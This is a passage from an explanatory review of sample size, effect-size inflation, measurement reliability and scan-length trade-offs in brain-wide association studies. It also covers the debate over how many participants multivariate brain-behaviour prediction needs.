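Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples more than nonindependence. Suppose researchers choose ten brain regions in advance, without using the results to select voxels. The true correlation is 0.40 in all ten, there are 20 participants, and the significance threshold is 0.005 to allow for ten tests. An observed correlation must be at least 0.60 to be significant, and each region has a 13% chance of reaching that. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. Choosing the regions independently doesn't prevent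 the inflation, because the researchers still pay attention only to the regions that pass the threshold.

Low power also makes an effect look more localised than it is. If neuroticism had a correlation of 0.3 with activity in half the brain, a whole-brain study of 20 people would probably find one or two small patches with correlations of 0.75 or more. The researchers would report a strong, specific link when the real one is weak and widespread. A second team would find different patches, and the two results would seem to contradict each other. In a real case that Yarkoni gives, a personality trait related to extraversion had correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 with activity in the anterior cingulate in 14 people, but the correlation was −0.28 in a follow-up with 53 people.

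Low power was also common in other areas of neuroscience, though not in all of them. An influential analysis of 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) put the median power at 21%. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that power varied widely between subfields. Power was particularly low in studies of candidate genes and in meta-analyses that had found no effect.

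A significant result from a low-powered study is also weak evidence of a real correlation. A study of 25 people gets a significant result 6% of the time when the true correlation is 0.06, and 5% of the time when it is zero. If half the edges tested had a true correlation of 0.06 and the other half zero, only about 54% of the significant results would reflect a real correlation. At 80% power, the figure would be 94%.

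### The precedent in genetics

Psychiatric genetics had the same problem earlier. Researchers picked a gene with a plausible role in depression, such as one involved in how antidepressants work, and compared its variants in a modest number of people with and without the illness. According to the review *Major Depressive Disorder*, they published more than 1,500 studies of over 200 such candidate genes, with conflicting results. Most of the samples were too small to detect the effect of a single variant.

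*Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a large, well-powered analysis in which Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes and found little evidence that any was related to depression. An expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits.

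Genome-wide association studies replaced studies of genes chosen in advance. Researchers now test common variants across the whole genome, apply a very strict significance threshold and pool their samples in large consortia. Marek and colleagues present this approach as the model for brain imaging and note that the samples grew from fewer than 100 people to more than a million. The strict threshold worked because the samples grew with it. With only a few hundred people, studies using that threshold would have found almost nothing, and the few effects they found would have been grossly inflated.

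Brain imaging studies should need fewer people than genetic studies because the effects they measure, though small, are larger than those of single genetic variants. But participants will be harder to recruit, and at $1,000 an hour, scanning a million people for an hour each would cost $1 billion. Brain researchers can also ethically change the brain with a drug or a course of therapy and measure what happens, an option geneticists mostly lack.

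### A personality study that did not replicate

Small studies of personality and brain connectivity were still appearing after the argument of 2009. In 2013, Gao and colleagues reported nine links between resting-state connectivity and two traits, extraversion and neuroticism, in 71 people. They treated each brain as a network of 90 regions. Eight links involved a region's betweenness centrality, the share of the network's shortest routes that pass through that region. The ninth involved how tightly the whole network clusters. They interpreted the results as support for a biological theory of personality.

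In *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) tested the nine links in 84 other people. They used the same network measures and a similar scan, which lasted 10 minutes instead of 8.5. None of the nine links was significant, and seven had changed sign. The strongest original correlation, −0.41 between extraversion and a region in the left temporal lobe, was 0.03 in the new sample. The correlation between neuroticism and the left amygdala, a structure involved in fear, went from 0.38 to −0.12.

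The original threshold explains much of this. Gao and colleagues accepted any result with p below 1/90, which allows about one false positive for every 90 tests. They tested five measures in each of 90 regions against two traits, so they ran 900 tests and could expect ten false positives. They reported nine links. With 71 people, a correlation had to be above roughly 0.31 to pass, and all nine were between 0.31 and 0.41.

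Jajcay and colleagues then ran the same 900 tests on their own data with the same lenient threshold. Seven associations passed, and none was among the original nine. For three further traits, they found 15 associations in 1,350 tests, the number expected by chance. After a standard correction for multiple tests, no association remained significant in either group.

The failed replication is weaker evidence against small true links. Jajcay and colleagues calculate that their study had 75% to 95% power, but this assumes that the original correlations were the right size. The calculation also uses a one-tailed threshold, although their tests were two-tailed, and correcting this lowers the range to roughly 65% to 92%. If the true correlations were 0.06, a study of 84 people would have had about 2% power at the two-tailed threshold. They also used a different personality questionnaire, whose scales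 only partly match the original ones. They accept that real links may exist and be much weaker than the 2013 study suggested.

### Using cross-validation to expose inflated effects

A laboratory with one small dataset can use cross-validation to partly check an association without waiting for someone else to repeat the study. Cross-validation tests the association on people whose data were not used to estimate it. Researchers routinely cross-validate models that combine many brain features, which can also give inflated results, but they rarely do so when they test one feature at a time.

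In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined the link between body mass index (BMI) and grey matter in structural scans of 3,401 German adults, some with depression and some without. They chose BMI because its links with brain structure are fairly strong and replicate well. In the full sample, BMI explained at most 3.6% of the variance in grey matter at any voxel, a correlation of −0.19.

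They picked five voxels with effects ranging from this maximum, 3.6% of the variance, down to zero, and drew 500 random samples at each of 18 sizes. With 25 people, the average estimate for the strongest voxel was 9.1% instead of 3.6%. For the voxel with no effect, the average was 5.6%, and one sample reached 43%. The correlation at the strongest voxel ranged from −0.73 to 0.60.

The averages are inflated because variance explained is a squared quantity and cannot be negative. Chance correlations of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, but each explains 9% of the variance. With 25 people and the seven other variables in the model, such as age, sex and scanner, chance alone should give about 6%, close to what Goltermann and colleagues found. These averages include every sample, so the inflation does not come from selecting significant results, which would increase it further.

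To cross-validate, they divided each sample into five parts. They estimated the relation between BMI and grey matter in four parts and used it to predict grey matter in the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test set. They then compared the prediction errors with and without BMI in the model. If the estimated relation was mostly noise, including BMI made the predictions worse, and the variance explained was negative. This usually happened in small samples, including for voxels with real effects.

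They define the "point of initial generalizability" as the sample size at which the 95% interval for the held-out result lies entirely above zero. The table lists it next to the number of people the sample-size formula requires.

| Variance explained in the full sample | Equivalent correlation, ignoring sign | Point of initial generalizability | People needed for 80% power at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
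| 3.6% | 0.19 | 100 | about 220 |
| 2.4% | 0.15 | 100 | about 330 |
| 1.6% | 0.13 | 150 | about 490 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 400 | about 1,570 |
| 0% | 0 | never | none is enough |

Goltermann and colleagues conclude that hundreds of people may be enough when the true effect is large. Their lower figures need careful reading because they describe the criterion as a positive result in 97.5% of samples, but their intervals look like intervals for the average over all 500 samples. For the voxel with no effect, even the upper end of the interval stayed below zero at every sample size, although some individual samples must have given positive results by chance. If so, 100 people is the sample size at which studies of the strongest voxel start to predict better than nothing on average. A single study of 100 people would still have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant effect.

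Cross-validation is better at exposing an inflated estimate than at replacing it with a correct one. In a small sample, a poor held-out result could mean that the effect is absent or that the study is too small to measure it, and a few badly inflated estimates still passed the test. With all 3,401 people, the estimates with and without cross-validation differed by only about 0.1% of the variance. The held-out people also came from the same cohorts as the rest. As *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* points out, a result can hold up in new participants with similar backgrounds and still fail in people of another age or social group.

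## How measurement error weakens the links, and what longer scans buy

A BWAS has measurement error as well as sampling error. A child who repeated the scan and the test a week later would get somewhat different results. Random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero on average, and recruiting more people does not remove that bias.

Researchers estimate noise by measuring the same people twice. Reliability is roughly the share of the variance in the scores that reflects lasting differences between people. A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0.5 means half of the variance is noise.

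### The attenuation formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect on correlations more than a century ago:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of scan × reliability of phenotype).

Random noise widens the spread of both the brain measure and the phenotype but doesn't change how much they vary together. A correlation is that shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, so noise shrinks it.

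Marek and colleagues give a reliability of 0.48 for connectivity in the ABCD data and 0.90 for the total score on the cognitive tests. Together, these reliabilities shrink a correlation to about 0.66 of its true size (the square root of 0.48 × 0.90), so an observed correlation of 0.06 implies a true one of about 0.09. By the sample-size formula, perfect measurement would cut the number of people needed for 80% power at p < 0.05 from about 2,200 to about 940. Most of this reduction would come from perfecting the scan. A perfect scan with the existing test would require about 1,050 people, and a perfect test with the existing scan about 1,960.

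If the measured correlation is 0.044, the cut-off without sampling error, the true correlation would be 0.067. Perfect measurement would then reduce the required sample from about 4,000 to 1,750.

Marek and colleagues say that more reliable connectivity measurements could raise the correlations "slightly", and they doubt that anyone will reach the theoretical maximum. The variance explained would rise only slightly, from 0.36% to about 0.8%, but halving the sample is a large gain for a laboratory paying for scans. Even so, the strongest ABCD correlation that replicated, 0.16, would rise only to about 0.24 with the same two reliabilities, near the bottom of the range researchers once assumed.

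Random error cannot explain the weak links between cortical thickness and symptoms. The reliability of cortical thickness is above 0.96, and that of the symptom questionnaire is 0.94, so perfect measurement would strengthen their correlations by no more than about 5%.

### How much scan length matters

The three large datasets offer a rough test, because their scans lasted 60 minutes in the Human Connectome Project, 20 in the ABCD Study and 6 in UK Biobank. The reliability of connectivity was 0.79, 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. In samples of 900, the cut-off for the top 1% of correlations with fluid intelligence also fell, from 0.12 to 0.11 to 0.09. With sampling error removed, the standard deviations of the underlying correlations were about 0.033, 0.027 and 0.011.

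Dividing these by the attenuation factors, using 0.90 for the cognitive test in each dataset, gives about 0.04 for both the Human Connectome Project and the ABCD Study. Measurement error could therefore explain the whole difference between those two datasets. UK Biobank's result is 0.02, but rounding in the published cut-off could put it anywhere between zero and 0.03.

Mejia, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations*, measured the loss more directly. They correlated each edge with total cognitive ability in 990 people from the Human Connectome Project, using between 5 and 30 minutes of scanning per person, and compared the results with an estimate of the correlations expected without measurement error.

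The loss also depended on how they cleaned the data. They compared a basic method, which subtracts signals related to head motion and the average brain signal, with ICA-FIX, which splits a scan into components and removes those that a trained classifier identifies as noise. They also tested censoring, which discards images taken while the head moved and, in its most aggressive version, neighbouring images too.

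| Scan time used | Cleaning method | Aggressive censoring | Share of the correlation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Basic | Yes | over 75% |
| Up to 10 minutes | Basic | No | well over 50% |
| 5 minutes | ICA-FIX | Yes | about 60% |
| 5 minutes | ICA-FIX | No | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | ICA-FIX | No censoring at all | about 30% |

With ICA-FIX, scanning for longer than 15 minutes added little. Aggressive censoring made things worse because it removed about a third of the scan from people who moved more than average, and the remaining images were not clean enough to make up for the loss. Researchers censor images because head motion can create false links, so keeping them is also risky.

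These losses are for the most reliable behavioural score in the dataset (reliability 0.935), and they would be greater for most others. A 75% loss would turn a true correlation of 0.20 into 0.05, so a very large study with short scans could estimate a weak correlation precisely and still badly underestimate the true link. Even so, the Human Connectome Project results make it unlikely that correlations of 0.20 are common.

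### Why a robust task can rank people poorly

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue ink. Nearly everyone shows this effect, and it replicates across laboratories. A BWAS could use it as a phenotype by scoring each person on how many milliseconds the conflicting word slows them down.

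In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students seven well-known tasks of this kind twice, three weeks apart. The reliability of the Stroop score was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, it was 0.40 and 0.57. One measure of how people associate numbers with left and right had a reliability of 0.22. The same students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91, so the students themselves were not unusually inconsistent.

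Hedge and colleagues calculated reliability as

variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Low reliability can mean that the measurement is noisy or that people barely differ. Experimenters want people to respond alike, because an effect of similar size in everyone is easy to detect in a small sample. They have therefore favoured tasks with little variance between people, but a BWAS needs that variance.

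Subtracting scores in one condition from scores in another makes the problem worse. In the first group, reaction times on flanker trials without conflict had a typical measurement error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74, which implies that people's true speeds had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds. Subtracting these times from those on trials with conflict removed much of the effect of each person's general speed. The error fell to 15 milliseconds, but the standard deviation of the true scores fell to about 12, so the error was larger than the differences between people.

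Many measures of brain activity during tasks are also differences between two conditions. This may be one reason task activation was no more strongly related to behaviour than resting connectivity was in the Human Connectome Project data.

If a brain measure and a task both have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 between them shrinks to an observed 0.25, and the sample needed for 80% power rises from 29 people to 123. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also shrinks standardised differences between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, contrary to what some researchers had assumed.

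Better tasks can make scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes tasks redesigned to push people to process the conflicting information, two of which produced reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. More trials also raise reliability, but *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that a stable, trait-like score may require testing on more than one day.

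### Unreliable phenotypes limit prediction

Noise in the phenotype also makes models that combine many connections less accurate at predicting a person's score. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to three reliable measures from about 550 adults. They trained models to predict the noisier scores from resting connectivity and tested the models on other people. When reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, the share of variance the models explained roughly halved, from 23% to 12% for total cognitive ability and from 19% to 10% for grip strength.

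The attenuation formula alone predicts a smaller loss. Variance explained is proportional to reliability, so a fall in reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 should reduce variance explained by a third. The additional loss probably arises because the models were both trained and tested on noisy scores.

Behavioural measures in the large datasets typically have reliabilities of around 0.6. Gell and colleagues found a median of 0.63 for 36 measures in the Human Connectome Project and 0.54 for 17 measures in UK Biobank. The more reliable measures were also easier to predict. The correlation between reliability and variance explained was 0.62 in the Human Connectome Project, 0.65 in UK Biobank and 0.85 in the ABCD Study. These correlations are weaker evidence than the added-noise experiment, because reliable measures differ from unreliable ones in other ways. Many of the reliable measures are composite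 scores for cognition, which may be more closely related to connectivity.

Large samples did not fully compensate for poor measurement. Using UK Biobank, the team predicted age from connectivity, with and without noise added to the ages. A sample of about 650 people gave the same accuracy when the age measure had a reliability of 0.81 as a sample of about 4,450 did when its reliability was 0.49. Higher reliability helped less for grip strength, which is less closely related to connectivity. The reliable sample had to be at least half as large as the unreliable one to match its accuracy. Accuracy improved much more with sample size for reliable phenotypes than for unreliable ones.

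Gell and colleagues conclude that studies do not always need 2,000 or more participants, since better measurement of phenotypes would lower the number required. They also warn that good measurement does not justify small samples, because most true links would still be weak.

### More people or longer scans

A research team with a fixed number of scanner hours can scan many people briefly or fewer people for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*. They computed connectivity from the first 2 minutes of each scan, then the first 4, and so on, and used it to predict scores with training sets of different sizes. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores in people outside the training set.

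For scans of up to 20 minutes, adding people and adding minutes per person were nearly interchangeable ways to improve prediction accuracy. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total scan time (people × minutes per person), so each doubling of the total raised accuracy by about the same amount. Beyond 20 or 30 minutes per person, extra people helped more than extra minutes. With the total fixed at 6,000 minutes, scanning 600 people for 10 minutes each predicted cognitive ability significantly better than scanning 100 people for an hour each.

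To explain this pattern, Ooi and colleagues split each prediction into two parts:

1. The average prediction, which is the same for everyone. Its error variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people in the training set, as it does for any average.
2. The amount by which a person differs from that average. The model calculates this by multiplying the person's connectivity values by weights learned from the training set. The error variance of the weights shrinks with 1/N and that of the connectivity values with 1/T, where T is the scan time per person. The error variance of this part therefore shrinks with 1/(N × T).

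Combining them gives

expected accuracy ≈ K₀ × √[1 / (1 + K₁/N + K₂/(N × T))].

K₀ is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited people. It depends on the strength of the true link and the reliability of the phenotype. K₁ sets the error that would remain with noise-free scans, and K₂ sets the additional error from scan noise. All three differ between phenotypes, and researchers estimate them by fitting the formula to observed accuracies.

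The two error terms add up to (K₁ + K₂/T)/N. Doubling the number of people halves the whole sum, but doubling the scan time halves only the K₂ part.

In the Human Connectome Project, 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted cognitive ability with an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the sample 3.5 times, to 700 people, raised the accuracy to 0.45, while lengthening the scans of 200 people 4.1 times, to 58 minutes, raised it only to 0.40. Putting these accuracies into the formula gives roughly 0.56 for K₀, 130 for K₁ and 3,300 for K₂. With 14-minute scans, the term that longer scans can reduce makes up about two thirds of the error sum. The two terms are equal at 26 minutes, and by 58 minutes that term's share is less than a third.

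Ooi and colleagues fitted the formula to 76 phenotypes from nine datasets, six with resting scans and three with scans during tasks. The participants included children, older adults and people with psychiatric or neurological illness. On average, the formula accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy across combinations of sample size and scan time (R² = 0.89).

For resting scans in the Human Connectome Project and the ABCD Study, that figure covers only the 36 of 96 tested phenotypes that the models could predict reasonably well and that followed the logarithmic pattern. With a looser criterion that let in less predictable phenotypes, the fit fell to about 75%. A few traits broke the pattern for another reason. Predictions of aggression improved with more people but hardly at all with longer scans, possibly because aggression's link with connectivity changes as people grow drowsy or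 restless in the scanner.

The formula also has no term that depends on scan time alone, so it implies that even two-minute scans would reach the maximum accuracy with enough people. For single connections, the attenuation formula implies the opposite, because a larger sample does not remove the bias. The training sets had at most about 1,800 people, too few to show whether very short scans would limit accuracy in larger samples.

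### Why 30-minute scans are cheapest

If scanner time were the only expense, the formula would favour short scans of many people. But every participant also costs money to recruit, test and screen, whatever the length of the scan. Ooi and colleagues calculate the total as

cost = N × (O + S × T/60),

where O is the overhead per person and S is the price of an hour of scanning.

The table applies this to the rough constants for cognitive ability, with O and S both set at $500. Accuracy is the same in every row, and the 10-minute scan is the baseline.

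| Scan time | People needed | Cost per person | Total cost | Total cost if there were no overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100% | $583 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 64% | $667 | 73% | 128% |
| 30 minutes | 52% | $750 | 67% | 155% |
| 60 minutes | 40% | $1,000 | 68% | 239% |

Lengthening scans from 10 to 30 minutes adds 29% to the cost of each participant and nearly halves the number of participants needed. Without the fixed overhead for each participant, the longer scans would triple the cost per person and so cost more than they saved.

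For a single phenotype, the cheapest scan time is √(60 × K₂ × O / (K₁ × S)), or about 40 minutes with these figures. It rises with the overhead and falls as scanning becomes more expensive. In one published example with a $1 million budget, the best scan length is about 35 minutes per person if the overhead is $500, and about 160 minutes if a PET scan for every participant raises the overhead to $5,000.

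Ooi and colleagues repeated the calculation for 108 scenarios, combining the nine datasets with three accuracy targets, two overheads ($500 and $1,000) and two scanner prices ($500 and $1,000 an hour). The cheapest scan length was at least 20 minutes in 85% of the scenarios. The best single choice was 30 minutes, which cost 22% less on average than 10 minutes.

Scanning for longer than the optimal 30 minutes wastes less money than stopping equally far short of it. A 50-minute scan still saved 18% compared with a 10-minute one. The best length varied from 20 minutes in two of the resting-state datasets to 60 in the ABCD Study, and it roughly doubled for connections involving deep brain structures, where the signal is weaker. Only the Human Connectome Project had both scans longer than 30 minutes and enough people to analyse, so the estimates above 30 minutes depend heavily on that dataset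 or on extrapolation.

Longer scans reduce the number of people needed, but small studies are still inadequate. With 30-minute scans, a study needs about 900 people to reach 80% of the maximum prediction accuracy and about 2,500 to reach 90%. For some phenotypes, that maximum may be close to zero. In *Comparing and Scaling fMRI Features for Brain-Behavior Prediction*, Schöttner, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used nearly an hour of resting data from each of 834 people in the Human Connectome Project and tried nine ways of summarising brain activity. They could predict cognition, age and sex from these summaries, but none of the nine predicted mental health better than chance.

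## Predicting traits from many brain features at once

The models in the scan-length studies predicted a person's score from thousands of connections together, which usually captures more of the link between brain and behaviour than testing features one at a time. In the ABCD data, the best single feature that replicated explained 2.6% of the variance in crystallised intelligence, while a model combining many connections explained about 15%. But a model with thousands of features can also fit noise far more easily, and researchers disagree about how many people are needed to distinguish real predictive power from chance.

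### How weak signals add up

Suppose 100 edges each have a correlation of 0.05 with reasoning. If the edges are unrelated to one another, their noise partly cancels when researchers add them together, and the sum has a correlation of 0.50 with reasoning. For k features that each have a correlation of r with the trait and ρ with one another, the formula is

correlation of the sum with the trait = r√k / √[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

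Overlap between features limits the gain. If the correlation between edges, ρ, is 0.1, the sum of the 100 edges correlates with the trait at only 0.15, and adding more edges of the same kind cannot raise that correlation above 0.16.

Edges differ in how strongly and in which direction they relate to the trait, so a model gives each one a weight and predicts the trait from the weighted sum. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. This fails when there are more features than people, because infinitely many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and most of them are useless for predicting the trait in anyone else.

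Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²,

where y is a person's actual score, ŷ is the predicted score, w is the weight of a feature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Edges that carry similar information end up sharing the weight, which averages out some of their noise.

Support vector regression (SVR) also penalises large weights. It ignores errors smaller than a chosen margin and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square, so a few unusual people have less influence. Before using SVR, Marek and colleagues reduced the brain features to principal components, which are combinations of features that capture the main ways people's brains differ. They kept enough components to explain half of the variance.

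Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) handles several phenotypes at once. It looks for one weighted combination of brain features and one of behavioural scores that go together as closely as possible:

maximise correlation(D₁w₁, D₂w₂).

D₁ is the table of brain features and D₂ is the table of scores, each with one row per person, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the features and the scores. A canonical correlation analysis (CCA) might find, for example, that people with a certain pattern of brain connections tend to have fast reactions and a good memory.

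### Why models look good on their own training data

All of these methods fit their weights to the training sample, including its noise. If researchers then test the model on the same people, it will look accurate even if the brain features are unrelated to the trait. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, demonstrated this by shuffling the outcome scores, so that each person's scan was paired with someone else's score. The in-sample correlation between the predicted and shuffled scores was still about 0.5.

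Ordinary regression can produce a high correlation in its own training data even when the features are unrelated to the trait. With p features of pure noise and n people, it explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in that data. For example, 50 noise features and 200 people give about 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50 between predicted and actual values.

CCA is even more flexible because it adjusts weights on both the brain and the behavioural measures. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) fitted CCA models to samples of UK Biobank participants, after compressing the brain measures and the cognitive scores to 20 components each. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in the training sample and −0.03 in people not used to fit the model. With 40 adjustable weights, CCA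 can produce a nearly perfect correlation among 50 people from noise alone.

The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* found that most psychiatric studies using CCA or a related method, partial least squares (PLS), trained and tested their models on the same people. Most also had fewer than the usual minimum of ten participants per feature, and some researchers recommend 40 or 50. *Mapping brain-behavior space relationships along the psychosis spectrum* reported a correlation of 0.85 in one analysis relating 180 brain features to 36 symptom measures, but also reported that the solution was not reproducible at the study's sample size. Ten participants for each of the 216 features would have required 2,160 patients.

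### The 2022 results

Marek and colleagues trained SVR and CCA models on up to 1,964 children from one half of the ABCD sample and tested the models on the other half. With the full training half, the average correlation was 0.46 in-sample and 0.17 out-of-sample, so the variance explained fell from 21% to 3%.

The best out-of-sample prediction was for crystallised intelligence, with a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores. This was easily the strongest link in the study, but predictions for an individual child would still be imprecise. On an IQ-type scale, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points, and a model with this correlation would reduce it to about 13.8.

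Prediction was worse when the researchers kept only the 5,000 to 15,000 features with the strongest individual correlations than when they compressed all the features into components. This suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the brain. Across the 41 phenotypes, out-of-sample accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the strength of the top single-feature associations, so traits with very weak associations mostly stayed hard to predict even when features were combined. The models' weights for individual features varied from sample to sample, even with nearly 2,000 children.

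### The case for smaller samples

Spisak and colleagues agreed that studies of single features need large samples, but they objected to the in-sample correlation of 0.46. They argued that such a correlation is not a valid estimate of how well a model predicts, so its fall to 0.17 is weak evidence about studies that cross-validate their models.

A repeat of the analysis with 1,003 adults from the Human Connectome Project used cross-validation within the first sample, and the inflation disappeared. On average, the cross-validated accuracy matched the accuracy in a separate replication sample, though it was slightly too low when samples were small.

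The team then estimated how many people a study would need to predict six phenotypes. They tried the SVR method from the 2022 analysis and ridge regression on partial correlations, which measure the link between two regions after removing what both share with the rest of the brain.

| Phenotype | 80% power with SVR | 80% power with ridge | 80% replication with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, cognitive ability and fluid intelligence | 375–400 people | 100–150 | 75–125 |
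| Episodic memory and cognitive flexibility | over 500 | 375 | 200–275 |
| Inhibition (the flanker task) | over 500 | over 500 | 375 |

Here, power refers to the cross-validated prediction in the first sample, and replication refers to a second sample. Each number is the size of a single sample, so a study and its replication together need twice as many people.

Spisak and colleagues concluded that 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six phenotypes. They warned against generalising too far from a few phenotypes in a high-quality dataset, but also worried that requiring thousands of participants would stifle research. Large consortia tend to choose well-tested tasks, and few study rare populations. In their view, researchers should try many new measures in small, carefully validated studies and scale up the promising ones.

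They also calculated that 801 people are enough to replicate, with 80% power, an already trained model that explains 1% of the variance. Training a model that good may take many more people.

### The reply

In their reply to the comment, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on the ABCD data. They tested 64 associations, pairing each of 32 cognitive and mental health phenotypes once with connectivity and once with cortical thickness.

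| People in the training sample | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|
| 75 | none |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 31% |

At 1,000 people, the rate was 44% for connectivity and 19% for cortical thickness. The most predictable pairing, connectivity with total cognitive ability, needed 200 people for training and another 200 for testing. Its accuracy was about 40% lower than in the Human Connectome Project, so the variance explained was nearly two thirds lower. The ridge method's advantage over SVR also disappeared in the ABCD data.

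Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues attributed the more favourable numbers partly to the choice of phenotypes. Apart from age, these were all cognitive tests, which correlate with one another and are easier to predict than psychiatric symptoms. Spisak and colleagues had picked five of the six at random, but only from phenotypes related to cognition.

The reply also disputed what the cross-validation had shown. A cross-validated accuracy is already an out-of-sample estimate, so on average it must agree with another out-of-sample estimate from the same dataset. Cross-validation does not change how closely the model fits its training data.

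Cross-validation has been standard practice for years, but it has not kept inflated results out of the published literature. Most published multivariate correlations lie between 0.25 and 0.9, shrink as samples grow, and resemble the in-sample results from the ABCD data much more than the out-of-sample ones. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues suspect publication bias and misuse of cross-validation, and they point to a competition to identify autism from brain scans. The longer the competitors worked with the data, the better their cross-validated results became, but the models with the best results did worse on data that nobody had seen, because choosing the best of many models is another way of fitting noise.

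### What the exchange settled

Spisak and colleagues were right that the 0.46 was inflated and that proper cross-validation removes this inflation on average. The gap between 0.46 and 0.17 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a cross-validated result fails to replicate. But cross-validated results still vary between samples. If the true accuracy is 0.30, a test on 75 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so results anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 would be unsurprising. When journals publish mainly the higher results, the accuracies in the literature are inflated even though every study used a sound method.

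The two teams also used "biased" in different senses. A cross-validated result from 75 people is a roughly fair estimate of how well a model trained on about 75 people predicts. But it underestimates how well scans could predict the trait, because accuracy rises with the size of the training sample. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes and found that averaging small studies did not remove this underestimate. For a single edge, the average of many small studies would be correct if researchers published them all.

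The ABCD results show that 75 to 500 people is not a safe general recommendation, but they don't show why the smaller samples failed. The ABCD participants were children scanned at 21 sites instead of one, and their shorter scans measured connectivity less reliably. The lower reliability would weaken correlations with single edges by about a fifth, according to the attenuation formula, so some of the lost accuracy may come from noisier scans rather than a more diverse sample.

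Very large samples would not make the remaining phenotypes useful for individual prediction. A model that needs a test sample of 1,000 people to reach 80% power has an accuracy of about 0.09, which means it explains less than 1% of the variance. Such a result could matter to a neuroscientist but would be almost useless to a clinician. Much of the argument about sample size depends on whether researchers want to show that prediction is possible, predict accurately, or identify which brain features matter.

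### Detecting that prediction is possible

Detection requires only that a model do better than chance on new people. In *From maps to models*, Sadil and Lindquist (2026) tested how often small studies achieve this with scans taken during tasks. They used seven tasks from the Human Connectome Project (384 people) and one emotion task from UK Biobank (42,578 people). For each person, they computed 4,950 connections between 100 brain regions, then trained ridge regressions to predict cognitive test scores and similar outcomes. They drew 100 random samples at each size, from 20 people upwards, and always tested the models on a fifth of the dataset that they had set aside.

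They conclude that samples of around 40 can be enough to detect whether an outcome is predictable, but this holds for only a few outcomes. With the full Human Connectome Project training set, scans from the language task could predict 24 outcomes, but samples of 100 people reached 80% power for only six of them. Samples of that size reached 80% power for five of 24 outcomes with the working memory task, and for three of 220 measures in UK Biobank.

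The size of the test set also affects whether a prediction is statistically significant. With all the training data, models based on the emotion task significantly predicted 14% of outcomes in the Human Connectome Project and 75% in UK Biobank. The two datasets had different outcomes, but the correlation needed for significance also differed. The Human Connectome Project's test set was a fifth of 384 people, or about 77, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.22. UK Biobank's test set had about 8,500 people, so a correlation of about 0.02 was enough. A study with a large test set can therefore show that an outcome is predictable even when the prediction is too weak to be useful in practice.

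Wang and colleagues asked whether a more narrowly chosen group would need a smaller sample. They applied CCA to 162 measures of white matter, the brain's wiring, and 43 measures from nine cognitive tests. They analysed the full UK Biobank sample, people with no recorded diagnosis, people with high blood pressure, and people whose medical records showed past or present problems with substance use. Within each group, they trained models on samples ranging from 50 people to half the group, repeated this 100 times at each size, and tested every model on the other half.

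| Group | People | Test correlation, 487 in training | Test correlation, largest training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance use | 4,725 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| High blood pressure | 7,768 | between 0.15 and 0.24 | 0.30 |
| No diagnosis | 6,676 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Everyone | 40,514 | between 0.15 and 0.24 | 0.33 |

With fewer than 213 people, the test correlations were indistinguishable from zero. Models for all four groups clearly outperformed models trained on shuffled data only once the sample size reached 487. The substance-use group reached a test correlation of 0.24 with 487 people, while the healthy group needed 1,116 to reach the same value. Changing the number of features altered the exact sample sizes, but the substance-use group always needed the fewest people.

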